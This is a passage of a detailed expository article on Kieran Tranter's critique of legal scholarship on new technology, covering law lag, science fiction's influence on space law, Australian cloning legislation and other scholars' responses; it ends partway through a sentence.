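# Kieran Tranter's critique of the "law and technology enterprise"

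## Legal writing on new technology, and Tranter's first objections, up to 2010

Kieran Tranter's critique of the "law and technology enterprise" concerns how legal scholars write when a new technology appears. While developing the critique, Tranter, an Australian legal scholar, taught legal philosophy and law and culture at Griffith Law School on Queensland's Gold Coast and was managing editor of the *Griffith Law Review*. Much of Tranter's research deals with science fiction and the early history of motor-car law, and the critique draws on both. The name "law and technology enterprise" dates from a 2011 article, but the objections are several years older.

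### Law lag and the instrumental view of law

Law-and-technology scholarship is legal writing about new machines and techniques, from railways to cloning to the internet. In a typical article, the writer takes one technology, examines how existing rules apply to it and where they give no clear answer, and then recommends a new statute, a licensing scheme, or sometimes leaving the matter to the courts. Pasquale and Cockfield (2018), in *Beyond Instrumentalism*, note that researchers traditionally kept to separate legal categories, such as copyright or the liability of intermediaries, and that the study of law and technology across legal fields dates largely from the two decades before they wrote.

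"Law lag" is the claim that legal rules fall behind technological change and must catch up. Suppose a statute on the transfer of property covers land and physical goods, and people begin to pay real money for objects that exist only inside an online game. A lawyer who calls this lag claims both that the statute does not fit these objects and that the legislature should amend it. Anyone can check the misfit by reading the statute, but justifying an amendment also requires showing that the misfit hurts somebody, that judges cannot handle it by analogy, and that waiting would do more harm than acting.

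The instrumental view of law treats law as a tool that the state can use for any purpose it chooses. On this view, the main question about a rule is whether it works, for instance whether a licence requirement would prevent more accidents than a ban, and at what cost. Lawyers today hold this view so widely that it is easy to take for granted. Tranter (2007), in *Nomology, Ontology, and Phenomenology of Law and Technology*, contrasts it with the older English idea that the common law had existed since time immemorial and that judges only declared it.

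### Lawyers ahead of the rockets

Lawyers sometimes get ahead of technology. Beebe (1999), in *Law's Empire and the Final Frontier*, looked back at the "golden age" of space law, which began with the first satellite launches of the late 1950s, peaked in the mid-1960s and ended in the mid-1970s with the last stages of the Apollo programme. Nicholas Katzenbach joked in 1958 that lawyers had already explored the Moon and Mars, and that "by comparison the scientists are barely off the ground." Lawyers of the period debated whether title to a space platform would pass by bill of sale, like a ship's cargo, or by deed, like a house. They proposed upper limits for national airspace ranging from 30 to 50,000 miles, and one drew up a scheme with as many as ten zones. Another wrote a Magna Carta of Space that recognised the sovereignty of the inhabitants of other planets.

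Beebe argues that lawyers wrote about space law out of professional anxiety. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American prestige and money went to scientists, and lawyers wrote openly about their own decline. Senator Kenneth Keating told them that they had to choose between greatness and oblivion. Beebe calls space law "cultural work" because, by discussing outer space in terms of property and sovereignty, lawyers reassured themselves and others that the future would still need lawyers, and this reassurance mattered more than whether the doctrine was coherent.

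In 1963, at the height of this activity, Chief Justice Earl Warren declared that "law has not kept abreast of science." Complaints that law lagged behind were thus common even while legal writing ran far ahead of the facts, which suggests that such complaints can express a profession's mood as much as any measured gap between law and technology. The evidence for this is limited, because Warren was speaking of science in general, not rockets, and Beebe infers the lawyers' motive mostly from their rhetoric. Some of the early legal work was also useful, since it contributed to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Beebe counts among the period's real achievements.

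In a 2002 article, Tranter argued that the space law of the 1960s and 1970s responded to hopes and fears about technology that were already present in 1950s science fiction.

### The Frankenstein article of 2007

If fiction shaped the law of outer space, it may shape legal writing on other technologies too. Tranter makes that case in the 2007 article using Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. In the novel, a scientist absorbed in technique builds a creature without thinking about the consequences. The creature can do good (it rescues a child) and evil (it murders its maker's bride). Society looks on helplessly, and no institution can restrain either the scientist or the creature. Tranter argues that much legal writing on technology tells the same story but adds law as the missing institution, which rescues a vulnerable society from dangerous technology.

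Tranter works through a 2003 article by the American law professor Glenn Reynolds on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Reynolds observes that society has yet to think through the wider implications of the research, lists possible benefits and harms, and spends most of the article on possible legal responses. He weighs the costs and benefits of a ban, compares nanotechnology with nuclear technology under military restriction, and examines how regulators have treated biotechnology. He rejects a ban and a military exception, and favours guidelines combined with licensing. He ends by hoping that the political system will act "with wisdom, rather than arrogance."

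Tranter objects to the view of law that allows Reynolds to compare legal techniques and pick the most effective, much as an engineer picks a component, but does not dispute the choice of guidelines and licensing itself. This view treats law as a power that is neither good nor bad in itself and does good only while a skilled person controls it, which also fairly describes Frankenstein's creature. A lawyer who uses law to control a dangerous machine has therefore brought in a second machine and taken on the scientist's role, which Tranter calls an irony. Tranter's article refers to "much" law and technology scholarship but gives no count, and one example cannot show how common the pattern is.

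Tranter anticipates two objections. One is that the observation may be interesting as theory but is superfluous to making policy. Tranter lends this objection some support by citing the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, for whom irony sets limits and so grounds a practical life, and doesn't reply to it directly. Tranter comes close to a reply in a series of blog posts from February 2007, when the article was still forthcoming. The series, which ends with *From Theory to Method* (2007), says that theory brings out the unstated assumptions behind practical research and so helps researchers improve it. Near its end, the 2007 article argues more concretely that scholars who know in detail how past laws came about could give better advice than those who, like Reynolds, leave the last step to political will.

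The other objection is that calling law a technological terror ignores all differences of degree. If law is a technology, the objection goes, people domesticated it long ago, and it is now as familiar as the car. Tranter answers that the car was the eleventh leading cause of death worldwide in 2002. This shows that familiar things can be harmful, but it does little to answer the point about degree. A critic can accept that legal techniques sometimes do great harm and still deny that a licensing scheme for nanotechnology is at all monstrous.

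Tranter's fuller answer draws on political theory. A tool needs a user, and in modern legal thought the user of law is the sovereign, the supreme lawmaker of a state. Tranter argues that since Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, law has counted as law because a sovereign validly made it, whatever its content. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later held office under the Nazis, took this idea to an extreme. He defined the sovereign as whoever can suspend the existing legal order, and he saw modern law as a technical apparatus that could serve any end equally well. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben went further and treated the concentration camp as the place where this power over human bodies is fully revealed. Tranter argues that law conceived purely as a tool contains no limit of its own on what a state may do with it.

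The article then turns to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that modern technology is a way of seeing more than a collection of machines. In this way of seeing, everything appears as stock waiting for use. Rivers appear as stores of energy, and eventually people appear as stock too. Tranter adds that law does as well. On Heidegger's account, scholars like Reynolds are only thinking as people of their time do, which partly excuses them but also leaves very little chance of escaping that way of thinking.

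Tranter's argument is most open to objection here. He acknowledges that rights, constitutions and the separation of powers exist to limit sovereigns, and a scholar can compare licensing schemes while believing that some are unacceptable however efficient they are. Tranter follows Schmitt in thinking these limits are weaker than liberals suppose. Readers who disagree can still accept the Frankenstein reading, which doesn't depend on Schmitt or Heidegger.

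Tranter also moves beyond Heidegger's pessimism. Drawing on Donna Haraway, a theorist of science who used the cyborg as an image of ordinary modern life, Tranter recommends studying how people actually live with laws and machines. One way to do this is through detailed history. Tranter's own study of the 1909 Motor Car Act in the Australian state of Victoria found that the Act grew out of public anxiety, the personalities of particular politicians, English models, lobbying by a young motoring club and a general belief that regulation was the most modern way to govern, rather than a simple reaction to the car. The other way is to read science fiction alongside legal scholarship. Legal writers on technology regularly make claims about what will happen if a technology develops in a certain way, a practice Tranter calls the "speculative jurisdiction." Since these claims already borrow from fiction,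 Tranter wants scholars to borrow openly and to use a wider range of books than *Frankenstein*.

### The blog exchange of February 2009

Two years later Tranter returned to these stories on the Law and Technology Theory blog, where a group of legal scholars took turns posting on human autonomy, law and technology. His *Stories of Autonomy, Technology and Law* (2009) describes two narratives behind legal scholarship on technology. The "technology story" starts from the idea that humans are tool users. In this story, tools freed our ancestors from nature, and law came later as a supplement. Tranter traces to it both the belief that law must "catch-up" with technology and the belief that nobody can or should regulate technological change. In the "legal story", law comes first. People left the state of nature by agreeing to a social contract, which brought peace, and peace gave them the leisure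 to invent things. Technology is secondary in this story and possibly a threat, but one that law can master. Tranter's example is Francis Fukuyama's call for law to save humanity from biotechnology.

The two stories explain, as the Frankenstein reading did not, how an article can complain that law lags behind technology and then propose a statute. Such an article treats law first as trailing technology and then as controlling it. Tranter remarks that some scholarship draws on both stories at once, in the guise of practicality, and this kind of article seems to be an example. One reader commented that the next task was to find out whether the stories match what happens in the real world. Another asked whether law might simply be a technology, which would make it odd to speak of law regulating technology. Tranter was sympathetic and wanted to treat law and technology alike, but warned that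 the idea descended from Schmitt and carried the dangers of Schmitt's thought.

Later that month, in *Turning the lenses inward*, Lyria Bennett Moses (2009) of the University of New South Wales asked whether scholars of virtual worlds, online environments such as Second Life, were repeating the mistake of Beebe's space lawyers. With a research assistant, Bennett Moses was compiling every article, but no books, on legal issues in virtual worlds that had appeared in print or online before the end of 2008. Bennett Moses then coded each article for the reasons it gave why its topic was important or urgent, allowing several codes per article. Bennett Moses admitted that the coding was subjective, because authors often implied their reasons in an introduction without stating them.

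Most articles gave some reason. Among those that treated the legal issues as important in themselves, the most popular was growth in users or profits. Quite a few pointed out that virtual transactions had real monetary value. Others mentioned court cases, government activity or the place of virtual worlds in their residents' lives, and some cited earlier media and academic interest, so the existing literature had become a reason for writing more. Bennett Moses found most of these reasons weak. Growth figures for Second Life proved no more than lists of achievements in space had proved in the 1970s, since fast growth may mean that early rules will soon be obsolete, or that the whole thing is a fad. One lawsuit, *Bragg v Linden Labs*, generated plentiful commentary even though it settled at a preliminary stage. Importance to users seemed a good reason, but ideally it needed evidence of what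 users were worried about. Bennett Moses concluded tentatively that "the jury is still out."

The first reply came from a commenter whom the others call James, a regular writer on virtual worlds. This was probably James Grimmelmann. The blog post *Virtual Worlds Talk Moves at Warp Speed* (2003) had recommended his account of a tax revolt in Second Life years earlier. James expected much of the law of virtual worlds to be mundane, but defended the subject as a test case for the power of companies that run online spaces, and as a new way to approach old questions such as what property is for. Bennett Moses conceded that some articles did this, but said that much of the literature was inward-looking, as in the example of bills of sale for space platforms, and that its authors had not yet justified this focus.

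Gaia Bernstein of Seton Hall Law School added that conversations between academics and the designers of virtual worlds might already have prevented conflicts. Researchers would miss this benefit if they only read articles, so Bernstein suggested interviewing the designers. Bernstein also asked whether anyone should direct scholars to more useful work if the literature did turn out to be a waste of effort, and thought that most legal scholars would say no.

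Bennett Moses agreed in the follow-up post *Technology bias* (2009), which puts the number of articles read at 126. Its aim was only to encourage self-reflection, but it also describes two drawbacks of the fascination with new technology. The fascination lets lawyers pretend that law is still in control, which was Beebe's point, and it draws attention away from older ways of doing the same thing. For example, drugs or devices that reshape a child's personality alarm people, but skilled parenting does not, though it also gives some children an advantage over others. Bennett Moses was more measured than Tranter about the story of law falling behind, calling it "sometimes pertinent" but adding that lawmakers also use it as an excuse for changes they want for other reasons. The American recording industry, for example, presented digital copying as a disturbance that required an "updating" of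 copyright law, although one could describe the same dispute without blaming technology.

The survey is the closest thing to systematic evidence from these early years, but it is limited. It covers one technology, the posts don't include totals for each reason, and Bennett Moses was coding for urgency rather than for Tranter's Frankenstein plot. It does show that authors in at least one active field rarely demonstrated that the law they called for was needed.

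### The call for papers of June 2010

In June 2010 Tranter invited scholars to a one-day workshop at Griffith Law School, planned for May 2011. The invitation, *The Laws of Technology and the Technologies of Law Event 2011* (2010), describes the scholarship directly, without using Frankenstein. Tranter writes that twentieth-century history is full of "crisis events," in which an emerging technology became a public concern and people called on law to channel, regulate or prohibit it. Most scholarship, in Tranter's view, reflects on these events less richly than one would expect. It reacts to worries about one specific technology and treats law narrowly, as an instrument of public policy for pursuing a desirable future. Tranter calls this "orthodox scholarship." Its author's task is mainly descriptive, to identify the "issues," "uncertainties" and "gaps" that policymakers and legislators should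 address.

In the invitation, Tranter called for work that would challenge the orthodoxy on the past, the present and the future. For the past, he wanted archival and cultural history in place of piecemeal studies that look only ahead, and for the present, methods from social science and literary studies. For the future, he repeated the philosophical challenge from 2007, that the orthodoxy conceives of law as "a machine that can be deployed," so the law people summon to deal with technology is itself technological. Bennett Moses and Bernstein had already agreed to speak. Tranter's own paper was titled "Gaming the Speculative Jurisdiction in Law and Technology."

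## The 2011 article: the template and what it hides

Tranter named the critique in "The Law and Technology Enterprise: Uncovering the Template to Legal Scholarship on Technology", published in *Law, Innovation and Technology* in 2011. He had used the phrase briefly in a 2009 comment under *Stories of Autonomy, Technology and Law*, which asked what a feminist law and technology enterprise would look like. In 2011 he applied it to a whole body of legal scholarship on technology, which he claimed follows a single template. That year he also published a companion article, "The Speculative Jurisdiction", about where lawyers get their pictures of the technological future. He has summarised both arguments several times since, often with a co-author and in discussing a new technology.

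Goding and Tranter (2023) give the most complete of these summaries in *The Robot and Human Futures*. They describe scholarship that turns hopes and fears about technology into legal analysis, in which scholars test whether existing rules are adequate, identify legal vacuums and suggest reforms. They present this as a general description of the field and do not list the writings it is based on. The companion article does specify its material, the legal literature on early space technology, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and virtual worlds.

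### The steps of the template

The template begins with the crisis event described in Tranter's 2010 call for papers, in which a technology becomes a public concern. Arvidsson and Tranter (2026), in *Ordering of Human-Artificial Intelligent Constructs*, cite the 2011 article for the term "crisis event" and apply it to AI. They point out that neither AI nor legal writing about it was new, but in 2021 and 2022 the public became aware of "semi-decent large language models", programs that generate text, and the subject suddenly seemed urgent. On this account, when scholars write depends more on publicity than on engineering. A lawyer who starts writing at that point also takes over a problem that journalists and politicians have already described.

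The scholar then imagines a future. Tranter usually calls the two main versions "cornucopian", meaning a future of technological plenty, and "dystopian". Tranter had already argued in *Terror in the Texts* (2002) that the two belong together, because science fiction and space law both present plenty as constantly threatened by its opposite. A scholar may also write in a prophetic tone without settling on either. Tranter's example in the 2018 chapter *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology* is *Code*, the American law professor Lawrence Lessig's book on how software constrains behaviour online. Tranter finds its language urgent and full of hypotheticals, and concludes that the horizon of law and technology is the future.

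In Arvidsson and Tranter's account of AI, the kind of law people want depends on the future they expect. People who expect plenty look to intellectual property, contract and company law, which let firms develop and sell the technology, while people who expect harm want a regulatory state that assesses risks, issues licences and runs specialist agencies. Arvidsson and Tranter add that this tension has run through Western capitalism for 150 years and reappears at every crisis event about an emerging technology.

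Next the scholar finds a gap or a lag, and whether there is one often depends on the future the scholar has just imagined. For example, under the old rule, the woman who gives birth to a child is its mother. This worked well enough while every woman who gave birth had conceived with her own egg. The rule starts to look inadequate once somebody imagines a doctor transferring an embryo made from another woman's egg, and a lawyer can imagine that years before a doctor does it.

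Other scholars agree that the claim of lag is common. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, calls it a "well-established idiom" that has gone unchecked for decades. Robb (2024), in *Hype and cultural imaginary in law and technology*, a chapter written with Tranter, suggests a motive for the claim. Law and technology scholars hype the need to "catch up" when they address lawyers, policymakers and the public, just as technology entrepreneurs hype their inventions to investors.

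The last step is a call for reform, which may mean a new statute or agency, or stronger property rights and a state that otherwise does not intervene. In *'The machine runs itself'*, a study of Australian cloning law, Goding and Tranter (2021) observe that scholars make many such calls but pay little attention to how laws have actually changed in response to technology.

### A tool and an act of imagining

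In their 2023 summary, Goding and Tranter name "an underlying positivist account of law" as one of two essential features of the enterprise. Legal positivism is the theory that a rule is law because the right institution made it in the right way, whether or not the rule is just. Goding and Tranter use the term more specifically, to mean that law is a tool people can use now to safeguard the future. Many positivists would object. Someone can hold that a statute is valid because Parliament passed it and have no opinion on whether statutes help manage the future.

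The instrumental view of law shapes the template more than positivism itself does. If a legislature can make law for any purpose, it can fill any gap, and scholars need only tell it which gaps to fill and with what laws.

The other feature is the scholar's imagination. When a technology is new, there are few accidents, disputes or judgments to study, so the scholar has to imagine who will use it and what will go wrong. Goding and Tranter hold that scholars draw what they imagine from the "cultural imaginary", the shared stock of images and stories about technology, much of it from science fiction. The two features depend on each other, since using a tool to safeguard the future requires some picture of that future.

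### What the template hides

Someone who moves straight from a present crisis to a future statute has little reason to study the past. In *Disrupting Technology Disrupting Law*, Tranter (2017) calls this neglect of the past a "surprising presentism" in writing about disruption. One result is that old disputes look new. If Arvidsson and Tranter are right that property and regulation have competed over each emerging technology for 150 years, a lawyer weighing them for AI could learn from how earlier contests ended.

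Tranter's complaint about history is fair if it concerns how earlier laws came about, but these scholars do not ignore the past altogether. Reynolds, Tranter's own example in 2007, compared nanotechnology with nuclear technology and biotechnology, but left out who wanted the earlier laws, who opposed them and what the drafters copied.

The template also hides how law and technology currently work together. In their cloning study, Goding and Tranter call much of the scholarship "chronologically dislocated". Such scholarship sets an inadequate legal present beside a projected future and seldom considers the processes and "agents of change" that might connect them. A reader learns what the law should say, but not which committee would draft it or whose objections would weaken it.

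Arvidsson and Tranter make a related point about AI. Law has already helped to shape the technology by the time a lawyer asks how law should respond, since companies build AI under contracts, company law and intellectual property rights. AI optimists describe this themselves, yet they and the pessimists both treat AI as an external "thing" that law then has to deal with. Cohen (2023), in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, also finds the usual question too narrow. Cohen writes that legal scholars of networked digital technology have concentrated on how law should respond to it and have spent much less time on what it might mean for legal institutions themselves. The technology greatly increased the capacity for detailed oversight and management, and Cohen asks what that means for the shape of those institutions.

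### The source of the imagined futures

The template also hides where scholars get the futures they analyze, which is the subject of Tranter's companion article. Its abstract, reprinted in the blog post *science fiction as spur to law* (2012), describes scholarship on law and technology as "a thoroughly speculative activity". Tranter points out that lawyers writing about technology repeatedly bring in science fiction, and that these references "locate and justify" what they write. Across the three literatures, he argues, science fiction supplied the images that gave substance to the lawyers' projections. In 2007 he had called lawyers' claims about the future the speculative jurisdiction, and he now gives that name to science fiction itself. A jurisdiction is ordinarily the territory or subject over which a court has authority, so the name suggests that science fiction sets the area within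 which lawyers can speak about machines that don't yet exist.

Tranter returns most often to the example of early space law. Citing the companion article, Goding and Tranter write that the space law of the late 1950s and early 1960s "embodied and projected" the fantasies of space opera, the adventure fiction about spaceships, distant planets and interstellar empires that filled American pulp magazines in the 1930s and 1940s. Tranter repeats the claim in *The magnitudes of law and science fiction* (2024), saying that pulp space opera gave the first generation of space lawyers their idea of space technology and its "fantastic possibilities".

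The claim fits much of the material Beebe collected. In 1958 no lawyer had seen a space platform change owners or dealt with the inhabitants of another planet, but readers of space opera could already picture traffic and politics in space.

However, the resemblance does not prove that lawyers borrowed from science fiction. Lawyers ask about title and sovereignty whatever the subject, and they could have taken ships and flags from the law of the sea rather than from pulp stories. Explicit references to science fiction are better evidence, and the companion article relies on them. Even these leave it unclear whether a lawyer took an idea from a story or added the story later to enliven an introduction.

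Tranter's 2009 comments suggest why the choice of fiction might matter. Stories set after a catastrophe, such as the *Mad Max* films, usually follow Hobbes in assuming that people without government and technology turn into violent animals. In much feminist science fiction, the collapse instead leaves peaceful communities that use technology to help them care for one another. Someone raised on the first kind of story will tend to ask how law can hold danger back, while the second kind might lead the same person to ask how law could help people look after each other. Tranter remarked that law and technology scholarship had so far built on only one of these founding stories, and a scholar who doesn't notice the source is unlikely to look for another.

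He finds the same kind of imagining in legal philosophy. H. L. A. Hart, a leading positivist, argued in 1961 that law forbids killing partly because people can easily kill one another, and that this could change if they became as well protected as animals with shells. Tranter notes that Hart did not need evolution to make the point. The 2024 chapter goes further and places science fiction deep within Hart's book *The Concept of Law*. But Hart was not predicting that people would grow shells, so the example shows only that a legal theorist used an imagined world, not that fiction shaped his theory.

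### Law as a technology

Finally, Tranter argues that the template hides the fact that law is itself technological, an irony he had drawn from *Frankenstein* in 2007. The point has changed little since. Goding and Tranter call it "a fundamental irony", and the abstract of the 2018 chapter, *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology*, again links it to the Frankenstein story.

"Technological" again has Schmitt's sense, describing a process that can serve any end. In their cloning study, Goding and Tranter quote Schmitt's example that, from a technological outlook, a "silk blouse and poison gas" do not differ in substance.

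Such a broad sense of "technology" weakens the irony. If any procedure that can serve different ends is a technology, then accounting and school timetables are technologies too, and it is less surprising that law is one.

Tranter's attitude has also shifted. In 2007 Tranter wanted an approach that "avoids the reduction of law to technology". In 2021 Goding and Tranter presented "law is technology" as a finding about Australian lawmaking and left others to judge its political implications.

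### Testing the argument

Legal articles are not mistaken just because they repeat a form. Doctors examine patients in much the same order because illness raises similar questions in different people, and legal articles may look alike for the same reason. Bennett Moses (2007) writes in *Recurring Dilemmas* that technological change is "often the occasion for legal problems". If so, one would expect lawyers to keep reporting them.

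Repetition can even be useful. Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* (2021) sets out a common classification of legal uncertainties, including gaps in the law and overlaps between rules. This makes it easier to compare a new technology with an old one, and so might supply some of the history that Tranter finds missing.

Tranter has a partial answer, because *The Laws of Technology and the Technologies of Law Event 2011* complains that orthodox scholarship works within a narrow frame, not that its conclusions are false. An article can correctly identify a gap without explaining how anyone would close it. But that omission is a serious fault only when it leads to bad results, and to show that, a critic would need a case in which a scholar recommended the wrong reform because the template had hidden something. Goding and Tranter's 2023 argument about robots comes closest. They contend that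 lawyers picture separate machines with bodies, while automated systems are increasingly neither separate nor embodied. If they are right, the borrowed picture has led lawyers to misdescribe the technology, which is a much stronger charge than repetition.

The template may also be too loose. In almost any proposal for legal reform, the writer describes a change, argues that the present rules are inadequate and recommends new ones, even if the subject is divorce or pensions and technology plays no part. The template also covers both demands for strict regulation and demands that the state not intervene. It even fits Tranter's call for papers, in which he says that "law faces profound technological change", calls existing scholarship inadequate and prescribes better methods.

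The two defining features narrow the template somewhat. A pensions article may treat law as a tool, but it probably won't rest on images from science fiction. The act of imagining is therefore the distinctive part of the thesis. The companion article, which names three literatures, supports that part better than the general summaries do. A stronger test would compare these literatures with legal writing on other subjects and count how often each relies on imagined futures. Researchers would also need to define in advance what falls outside the template, such as an article that concludes only that existing law is adequate for a new technology.

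Evidence that scholars borrow from fiction does not show that their forecasts are wrong. Goding and Tranter quote the writer Thomas Disch, who observed that the rocket daydreams of the early twentieth century "evolved into NASA's hardware". A lawyer who had taken the idea of space travel from pulp fiction would have been right about rockets, though not about space empires.

Tranter can accept this, since "The Speculative Jurisdiction" repeats his 2007 advice that scholars should engage with more science fiction. In their chapter, Robb and Tranter likewise reject the idea that scholars who discover hype should "double down on rationality", and urge them instead to take the speculative and emotional effects of the cultural imaginary seriously.

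A legislature that read more widely would have more futures to consider, but it still would not know which are likely, and it has time to prepare for only a few. To judge likelihood, it would also need evidence about costs, engineering and how people actually use the machines. The stated purpose of taking the imaginary seriously is "to better legislate for desirable human technological futures". That is close to the view of law as a tool for safeguarding the future, which Goding and Tranter list as the first feature of the enterprise.

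## Later studies and other scholars' responses, 2011 to 2026

By 2017 lawyers increasingly described new technology as "disruption", a sudden upheaval that existing law must manage. Tranter objected that this framing lacks both a sense of the past and a coherent vision of the future. Writers who use it predict a "tsunami" of change, yet assume that the forms of modern law will survive unchanged. For example, a writer might forecast that software will transform medicine, work and transport, then recommend a new licensing statute as though legislatures and agencies would stay the same. Tranter's larger worry is that digital technology is already transforming law, and that lawyers who trust modern law to manage the upheaval don't notice.

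The two beliefs do not strictly contradict each other. Legislatures and courts survived the arrival of the railway and the car, and a lawyer can reasonably expect them to survive the arrival of software. The worry about law's form has more support. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, the legal scholar Roger Brownsword (2019) recalls that a drone sighting closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018. The government changed a rule by widening the no-fly zone around airports to three miles, while others wanted equipment that would make it impossible to fly a drone near an airport. Such equipment would achieve the purpose of a rule without anybody having to obey one, and a lawyer who looked only for gaps in the rules would miss it.

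Brownsword also writes about disruption but traces it to early industrialisation, when courts in England and the United States began to convict sellers of adulterated food without proof of intent. Tranter's charge that writers on disruption neglect the past therefore fits some of them better than others.

Tranter and five colleagues also studied how lawyers talk about technology in their own profession. *The Professions Engagements with LawTech Narratives* (Webley, Flood and colleagues, 2019) identifies three narratives, in which technology augments, disrupts or ends the present way of providing legal services.

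### Cloning law after Dolly

Tranter's 2018 chapter *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology* discusses cloning, a case in which calls for law led to legislation. In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a Scottish sheep and the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. According to the chapter, legislators, health departments, law reform commissions and law schools treated Dolly as "a future that must be stopped". Their concern soon covered reproductive cloning, which would produce a cloned child; therapeutic cloning, which produces embryos for medical research; and embryonic stem cell research. Tranter argues that the resulting laws responded to visions taken directly from science fiction and followed the Frankenstein plot he had found in legal scholarship in 2007.

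Goding and Tranter then examined 23 years of Australian law on cloning and embryo research, using four official reports, the statutes, the parliamentary debates of 2002 and 2006, press coverage and earlier research. They analysed this material using Carl Schmitt's 1923 criticism of parliaments, which held that small committees made the real decisions behind closed doors and public debate was only for show. Following Schmitt, they looked for the influence of experts, repetition, and consultation that defuses conflicts over values without resolving them, which Schmitt called "neutralisation".

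| Report | Who wrote it | Public submissions | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Health Ethics Committee, 1998 | Five members, mostly scientists, ethicists and lawyers | None sought | The health minister asked a parliamentary committee to review the report |
| Andrews, 2001 | Members of Parliament | About 350 | Two Acts of 2002 banned human cloning and allowed licensed research on surplus IVF embryos |
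| Lockhart, 2005 | Six experts, with a former judge in the chair | 1,035 | A 2006 Act allowed therapeutic cloning under licence |
| Heerey, 2011 | Five experts, with a former judge in the chair | 264 | The law stayed the same |

The politicians on the Andrews committee also deferred to experts. Their report referred to the 1998 report 161 times, and they mostly worked out how to turn its four recommendations into legislation. Parliament accepted in substance all but one of the Lockhart report's 54 recommendations. Many members praised the committees' expertise, and Julie Bishop, the minister who had appointed the Lockhart committee, recommended its report to colleagues as a guide for their votes.

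The Andrews committee catalogued submissions on reproductive cloning for twenty pages, then agreed with the "emphatic opposition" without explaining which reasons had persuaded it. The 2002 Acts required a review after three years, so passing them set up the next inquiry. Goding and Tranter call this sequence "report, law, repeat". They conclude that law-making was a highly automated process in which experts managed competing values, and that in this sense "law is technology".

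The evidence is strong for expert influence but weaker for automation. In 2002 the Cabinet decided to ban research on surplus embryos, against the Andrews committee's advice, and then changed its decision. In 2006 Prime Minister John Howard announced that the Cabinet had rejected the Lockhart report. After a backlash from colleagues, he allowed a free vote on a bill that a senator had introduced without government support. These look like ordinary political decisions that could have gone the other way. Members who praised a report may also have agreed with it before reading it.

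The repetition also stopped. Parliament did not enact the stronger licensing powers or the further review after five years that the Heerey committee proposed. Goding and Tranter acknowledge this, but point out that the committee mainly advised keeping the existing law, which Parliament did. If the theory counts as confirmed whether Parliament acts on a report or does nothing, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

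Goding and Tranter also ask whether Australia is a special case. The political scientist Hugh Collins called it a "Benthamite society", after Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who wanted legislators to keep reforming the law for the general good. Australia has many standing bodies that investigate problems, consult the public and propose legislation. Goding and Tranter accept that these bodies may make the pattern unusually visible, but they think it reflects modern law-making more generally. Their study covers only one subject in one country, so it cannot settle the question.

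The two cloning studies are only partly compatible. Science fiction helps explain the ban on reproductive cloning. Newspapers illustrated this kind of cloning with the prospect of copying history's villains, and the committees barely debated it. Science fiction explains less about the licensing of embryo research, where people disagreed about the moral status of the embryo and the press gave more space to both sides.

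The Australian history also shows that scholars' reform proposals can have influence. Loane Skene, an expert in health law and ethics, sat on both the Lockhart and Heerey committees. Goding and Tranter accept this point and base a further criticism on it. They argue that technology lawyers belong to a "techno-elite" that advises governments and sits on commissions, yet rarely examine their own role.

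### Who has taken up the critique

Few scholars seem to have argued directly with the 2011 article. Its most prominent users are Tranter and his co-authors, who usually cite it briefly and for different points. Goding and Tranter cite it on the futures that scholars imagine, and Arvidsson and Tranter cite it for the term "crisis event". In his 2021 book review, *Penny Crofts and Honni van Rijswijk (2021) Technology*, Tranter cites it for the claim that technology lawyers treat legal study as a formal exercise with enacted rules.

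The review also discusses Michael Guihot, who argued in 2019 that technology law is coherent because its approach ties together technologies, their applications and the regulatory responses to them. Tranter accepts this description but treats the unity Guihot sees as a sign of the field's narrow, practical outlook. As an alternative, Tranter praises Crofts and van Rijswijk for studying the slave trade, the growth of negligence law alongside industrial capitalism, and changing ideas of theft. This history lets them treat online platforms as corporations whose behaviour is already familiar, where other scholars see something new.

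Other scholars reached parts of the critique in their own ways. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses 2007) appeared four years before Tranter's article and is more moderate. Bennett Moses thanks Tranter for his insights, so the two were already in contact. The essay argues that talk of law losing a race with technology overstates the problem, because older law usually applies without confusion. For example, nobody wants new traffic rules for cars with electric windows, and a Massachusetts court accepted a name typed at the end of an email as a signature because earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams.

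In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020), Liu, Maas and colleagues criticised lawmakers and scholars for playing "whack-a-mole" with AI. Their example is deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. Virginia banned their use in non-consensual pornography in 2019, and California and China soon passed their own bans. Liu and colleagues object that such laws are shaped more by a technology's publicity than by its effects, and leave out fake text and cruder ways of faking video. Their complaint resembles Tranter's account of crisis events, but they propose a general model to help people regulate better.

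Kaminski (2022), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, comes close to Tranter's interest in imagination. She borrows from Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel the idea of an "imagined regulatory scene", the setting that people picture when they discuss a policy, and argues that the social use of technology can change it. For example, people who picture trespass as someone climbing a fence may have to reconsider when a neighbour flies a camera over it. Tranter asks instead where people's picture of the technology itself came from.

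Schrepel (2022), in *Law + Technology*, instead criticizes the classical approach for concentrating on the harms technology causes. Tranter's template covers hopes as well as harms, so the two critics disagree about what is typical of the field.

Brownsword openly defends something close to the instrumental view that Tranter criticises. He distinguishes three ways of thinking. A "coherentist" lawyer asks how existing doctrine applies to a new technology, a "regulatory-instrumentalist" asks whether the rules serve their policy purpose, and a "technocratic" regulator considers using technology in place of rules. Brownsword wants lawyers to see legal rules as one regulatory tool among several. But he also limits the use of these tools, since he holds that a regulator's first responsibility is to protect the commons, his term for the essential conditions for human social existence. This partly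 answers Tranter's 2007 fear about law without limits.

Goding and Tranter reply that Brownsword leaves open how officials should choose their ends and means, and they describe his book *Law, Technology and Society* as essentially a blueprint for techno-elites. In the more recent *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology* (2025), Brownsword calls for more attention to the limits of governance itself and treats law as one imperfect governance project among others.

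### The case for the ordinary practice

The best defence of the scholarship that Tranter criticises is that technology really does cause legal problems, and somebody has to solve them. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, also from 2007 and so not a reply to the 2011 article, Bennett Moses sorts complaints about law lag into four kinds of problem:

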